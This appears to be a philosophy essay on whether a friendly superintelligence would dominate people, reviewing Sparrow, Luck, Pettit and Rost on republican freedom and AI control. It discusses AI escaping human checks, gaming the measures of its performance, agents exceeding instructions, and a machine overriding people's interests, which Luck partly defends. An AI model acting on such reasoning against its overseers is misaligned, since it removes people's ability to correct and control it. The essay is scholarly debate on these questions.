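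## A friendly superintelligence as master

In 1970, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that if computers ever got control, people might never get it back. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people would be unfree even in that lucky case.

Some researchers fear that someone will build a *superintelligence*, a machine that is far better than humans at almost every kind of thinking. They call the task of making sure it cares about people the "Friendly AI problem". Sparrow replies that solving this problem would only give people a kind master.

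He assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence is a real prospect, though he says he struggles to form an opinion about how likely it is. He also assumes that such a machine would have wants and act on them, so he gives no reason to reject the claim that AI systems have no will. Someone who thinks no machine could have a will can agree that a superintelligence would be dangerous and still consider it a hazard rather than a master.

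### Why kindness is not a check

Sparrow's argument has four premises:

1. People are unfree if an agent has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices whenever it wanted to.
3. People would have no means of stopping it.
4. Its kindness would not give them control over it.
5. So even a friendly superintelligence would make people unfree.

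The first premise is Pettit's theory. For the second and third, Sparrow relies on what he calls "an article of faith" among writers on superintelligence, that such a machine could outwit any attempt to limit its power. This is fair against those writers. They worry about whether the machine will be friendly because they think nobody could stop an unfriendly one, so they can't reject these two premises without giving up most of their worry. Other readers may want an argument for the two premises.

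Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that legislators can control an independent central bank because they can judge its results and change its mandate. The bank is also subject to several checks that don't all fail together. If its reasoning is obscure, it still has to answer to a committee, and politicians can replace its governor. Rost argues that these checks would all weaken at once if a machine were far more capable than its overseers, because each check depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate what the machine does. A legal right to overrule the machine would provide little control if nobody could exercise it in practice.

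Some checks require less understanding, such as a tribunal's order to restore a benefit, but a superintelligence could presumably get around those too.

Rost concludes that republican theory needs new work to deal with this case, because it doesn't explain what it would mean to contest a decision that nobody can understand. This seems to be a problem more for the republican remedy than for the definition of domination, which applies easily enough because the machine would have power that people didn't control.

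The fourth premise extends the case of the kind master. Sparrow says a dictator who interferes with people only for their own good is still a dictator. He also considers a more modest machine that asks people what they want, listens to their discussions and carries out their decisions. He grants that AI can be useful in this way, but he thinks a government leaves its citizens free only if it both has to justify itself to them and can be stopped by them when they aren't convinced, as a last resort by being overthrown. The machine might listen carefully for centuries, but it would be listening only because it wanted to.

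### The eyeball test

Sparrow supports his conclusion with Pettit's eyeball test, on which free people can look one another in the eye. Pettit uses this test to settle both which choices a society must protect and how well it must protect them. The protected choices must be ones that everybody can exercise and enjoy at the same time, so they include speaking one's mind but not addressing a crowd whenever one likes.

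Sparrow notes that an AI system probably wouldn't have eyes to look into, and that looking into its security cameras wouldn't reassure anyone. We would have a strong incentive to pander to it, as cats and dogs please the people who feed them. Making plans would also be hard, because we would always have to wonder how our superiors might respond.

He describes the test as checking whether people *feel* dominated, and adds that people usually judge their relationships accurately. Pettit's own version depends on whether they have good reason for fear or deference. A timid person who is afraid without good reason is therefore not dominated, while someone who defiantly ignores a good reason for fear is still dominated. The difference matters here because people might come to love a friendly superintelligence, and children who grew up with it might never think of fearing it. They would pass a test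 of feelings but could still fail Pettit's test.

Sparrow also says that we couldn't be a superintelligence's equals, but inequality alone is not enough to fail the test. Pettit allows free people to differ a good deal in wealth and influence, provided that none of them can interfere with the others' basic liberties. By the same reasoning, the superintelligence would fail the test because of what it could do to people, not because it was more intelligent. The word "pets" suggests a complaint about status as well, but Kolodny would reject that complaint, since he thinks only a natural person can outrank anybody.

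What the test implies is less clear if nothing could ever change the machine's goodwill. The woman in the flat has reason to placate the benefits office's AI agent because its opinion of her could change. If a superintelligence's goodwill could not change, people would gain nothing by flattering it, and it is hard to say what they would have to fear.

### A machine that could never want to harm us

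Some researchers do want this kind of goodwill. They count a machine as friendly only if it will never become unfriendly, so it would have to start out wanting to serve people and never want to change its motives. Sparrow admits that this possibility pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he still thinks such a machine would dominate people as long as it *could* harm them if it wanted to. People would be free only if its design made it impossible for it ever to want to harm them.

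Pettit makes a similar distinction. He thinks only an external check or a disabling internal barrier takes an option away from an agent. A man who faints at the sight of blood can't perform an operation, but one who merely finds surgery disgusting still can, though he prefers not to. Pettit allows that someone's ability to interfere may vary with how agreeable they find intruding, so strong reluctance might reduce domination somewhat without ending it.

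Current AI training seems to produce reluctance at best. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions but carried on.

Sparrow has three doubts about building a real barrier:

- A machine with such limits on its desires might not be an agent, or "genuinely" intelligent.
- People probably couldn't impose the limits on a superintelligence.
- Fixing the machine's motives would make mistakes more dangerous, because its permanent idea of what is good for people might differ from theirs.

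In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies to the first doubt. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture an innocent child for fun, but they are still agents. A perfectly good God would be unable to have any immoral desire, and philosophers don't usually conclude that God would not be an agent. So being unable to have thousands of possible desires, rather than just one, doesn't seem to rule out agency either.

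List and Pettit's example of a robot supports the same point without theology. They count the robot as an agent even though it only ever wants bottles and glasses to stand upright. Sparrow's doubt would not help his conclusion in any case, because on Pettit's theory a machine that lost its agency by being built to be harmless would not be anyone's master.

The barrier itself has a more serious problem, because Sparrow sometimes describes it as preventing the machine from acting against people's *wishes* and sometimes as preventing it from acting against their *interests*. Suppose a man wants to climb a dangerous mountain. A machine that can't act against his interests may lock him in his house until the weather improves, or permanently. In a passage Luck quotes, Pettit calls this kind of paternalism a clear case of domination, because one party imposes its own view of what is good for the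 other. So a machine could be incapable of wanting to harm anyone and still have uncontrolled power over everyone.

To leave the climber free, the machine would have to be unable to interfere with him except in ways that he and his fellow citizens controlled. That would make it obedient, which is different from being kind, and it would then matter whom it obeyed. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares virtuous AI systems with systems built to be subordinate. It argues that if people shared the world with virtuous and extremely capable systems, whether people flourished "would not be entirely up to us". Subordinate systems would be less likely to cause a catastrophe for humanity and would give some people more control, but those people could also push the systems into unsafe behaviour. A republican would add that everyone else might then have human masters with an extremely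 powerful instrument. The same would be true if the engineers who installed the barrier could remove it whenever they liked.

A permanently friendly superintelligence divides republicans from their critics more sharply than a kind human master does. Carter and Kramer think the slave's problem is the risk of interference, and they accept that his unfreedom is therefore a matter of probability, as Goldwater notes in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*. With a human master, the probability of interference is never quite zero, so both sides can say that the slave has lost some freedom. If a superintelligence were certain never to interfere, Carter and Kramer would have no reason to think it made anyone less free, but Sparrow would still call it a master as long as it had the ability to interfere. Our intuitions may not settle this disagreement, because it is hard to imagine a powerful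 being without also imagining that it might change its mind.

### Luck's comparison with God

Luck uses air travel to explain why it matters whether the best outcome is a good one. People accept the risk of a plane crash because they will probably arrive safely. Nobody would board a plane if the best that could happen was a hijacking that everyone survived. If living as a machine's pet is the best we can hope for and is bad, we can reject superintelligence without estimating the odds of anything worse.

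He then tests Sparrow's reasoning by applying it to God:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. If so, we should not want God to exist.
4. So we should not want God to exist.

Luck's argument is aimed at people who would *like* God to exist, including unbelievers who wish they could believe, and it doesn't depend on whether God exists. It doesn't rely on any particular religion either. It requires only a being at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as a friendly superintelligence, and that being may never intervene in the world, though it could.

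He looks for a difference that would explain why a superintelligence would dominate people and God would not:

- *Goodness.* God would be perfectly good, but if benevolence doesn't excuse a machine, it doesn't excuse God.
- *Consultation.* God might consider people's wishes before sending a flood, but they couldn't remove God from power if they disagreed. Some religions hold that God has already given people control by giving them free will. Luck answers that free will is necessary for the kind of control Pettit has in mind, but not sufficient.
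- *Agency.* God's inability to want evil is not usually thought to prevent God from being an agent.
- *The eyeball test.* God would be even further above us than the machine.

None of these differences helps, so Luck concludes that someone who accepts Sparrow's argument and wants God to exist has to reject one of its premises.

Luck also finds a hint that Pettit might disagree with Sparrow. In 1997, Pettit wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the republic he had described. Luck concedes that this may be a figure of speech. The remark is weak evidence, since Pettit was worrying that human officials might not live up to his safeguards, not proposing to do without them.

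A republican can accept much of the comparison. Latin-speaking Christians called God *dominus*, the word for a slave's master, and many believers would readily agree that they live at God's mercy. They would find it harder to accept that they should therefore wish God didn't exist. Someone with no religious commitments might accept even that, and Luck's argument would then give them no reason to change their mind about machines.

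Unlike God, a superintelligence would also be something people built. A company that built one would put everyone else under the machine's power, probably without asking them. This wouldn't make the machine any more of a master than God would be, but it would give people a complaint against the company that has no counterpart in religion.

### Whether the loss of freedom would be bad

Luck would give up the premise that we should want to be free, at least without qualification. He imagines two futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps people develop technologies that slowly corrupt them. To protect their lives of luxury, these people decide to attack any alien civilisation that has such a machine or might soon build one. In the first future, the machine can't act against people's interests, and they go on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the machine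 can act against their interests, and it stops them. The machine dominates people only in the second future, yet Luck thinks that future is plainly better.

Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, as much as we can have while leaving room for someone to interfere when that is right. A good dominator would also treat the loss of freedom as a reason not to interfere. It would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding a child slightly too harshly. In support, Luck cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents must have some uncontrolled power over their children because children couldn't otherwise get the care and intimacy they need. He uses this example to show that domination is sometimes permissible, not to claim that adults are like children.

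Luck and Sparrow disagree less than it seems. Luck accepts that the machine would dominate people and denies only that this must be bad overall. Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets, although he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. Pettit says that non-domination need not be the only value in ethics or politics.

The example of the aliens is also less damaging to republicans than Luck suggests. The people in it are about to become masters, and republicans have always wanted would-be masters to be restrained. They would ask whether anyone controls the restraint, but a power to stop people from doing wrong can itself be controlled. While they were still decent, people could instruct the machine to stop them from committing atrocities, and could agree that any change to the instruction would take effect only after a long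 delay. They would then be like Andrea, who gave Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and told him to ignore her pleas. This would work only if the machine were bound to follow the instruction and people didn't use the delay to plan their attack.

The comparison with parents has limits too. Children usually grow out of their parents' power, and other adults can step in if the parents abuse it. A superintelligence's power might be permanent, and nobody would be able to step in.

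In their direct reply to Luck, *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call his approach highly problematic if we understand how the machine works and even more problematic if we don't. Ignorance would make things worse because Luck would accept only a machine that interferes for the right reasons, and people who didn't understand the machine couldn't tell what its reasons were. They could try to judge it by its results instead, but Rost points out that such a machine could anticipate how people would measure its performance and influence the measurements. Luck himself is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator.

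### Systems with less power

Sparrow ends by asking whether people should do AI research at all if it really might lead to superintelligence. That question is about a power that nobody could check, so it doesn't extend to the AI agent at the benefits office. People don't have to abolish that agent, because courts and tribunals could still check its power.

But his point about kindness doesn't depend on superior intelligence. The cook is at the boy king's mercy even though the king isn't clever. Similarly, the benefits office might reach the last of the five stages, where it depends on an AI agent it can no longer correct, even if that agent is fairly ordinary. If the agent has a will, paying the woman on time for six years doesn't make her free. We can't tell from Sparrow's argument whether it has one, because he takes the superintelligence's agency for granted.

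A system also doesn't need power over everything to dominate someone. Pettit describes several ways in which domination varies, including whether the power is temporary or lasting, whether its holder can remove an option or only penalize it, and how much difficulty or danger the holder would face in using it. A superintelligence would rank near the top in each of these ways, in every part of life. The office's agent has power over one woman's income, and it can't forbid her to speak or travel. But within those limits its power is lasting, and the agent can use it with almost no difficulty or danger. By contrast, a brilliant system that could only answer questions about chess would have no power over her.

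Weaker systems might also gain power without becoming much more intelligent. Rost describes how a legislature that sees an AI system do well in one field might reasonably put it in charge of another, and then another. Each decision could be lawful and democratic, but together they would leave elected bodies with less and less authority. An emergency could speed this up, because a system that exceeded its mandate and ended a crisis would probably get approval afterwards.
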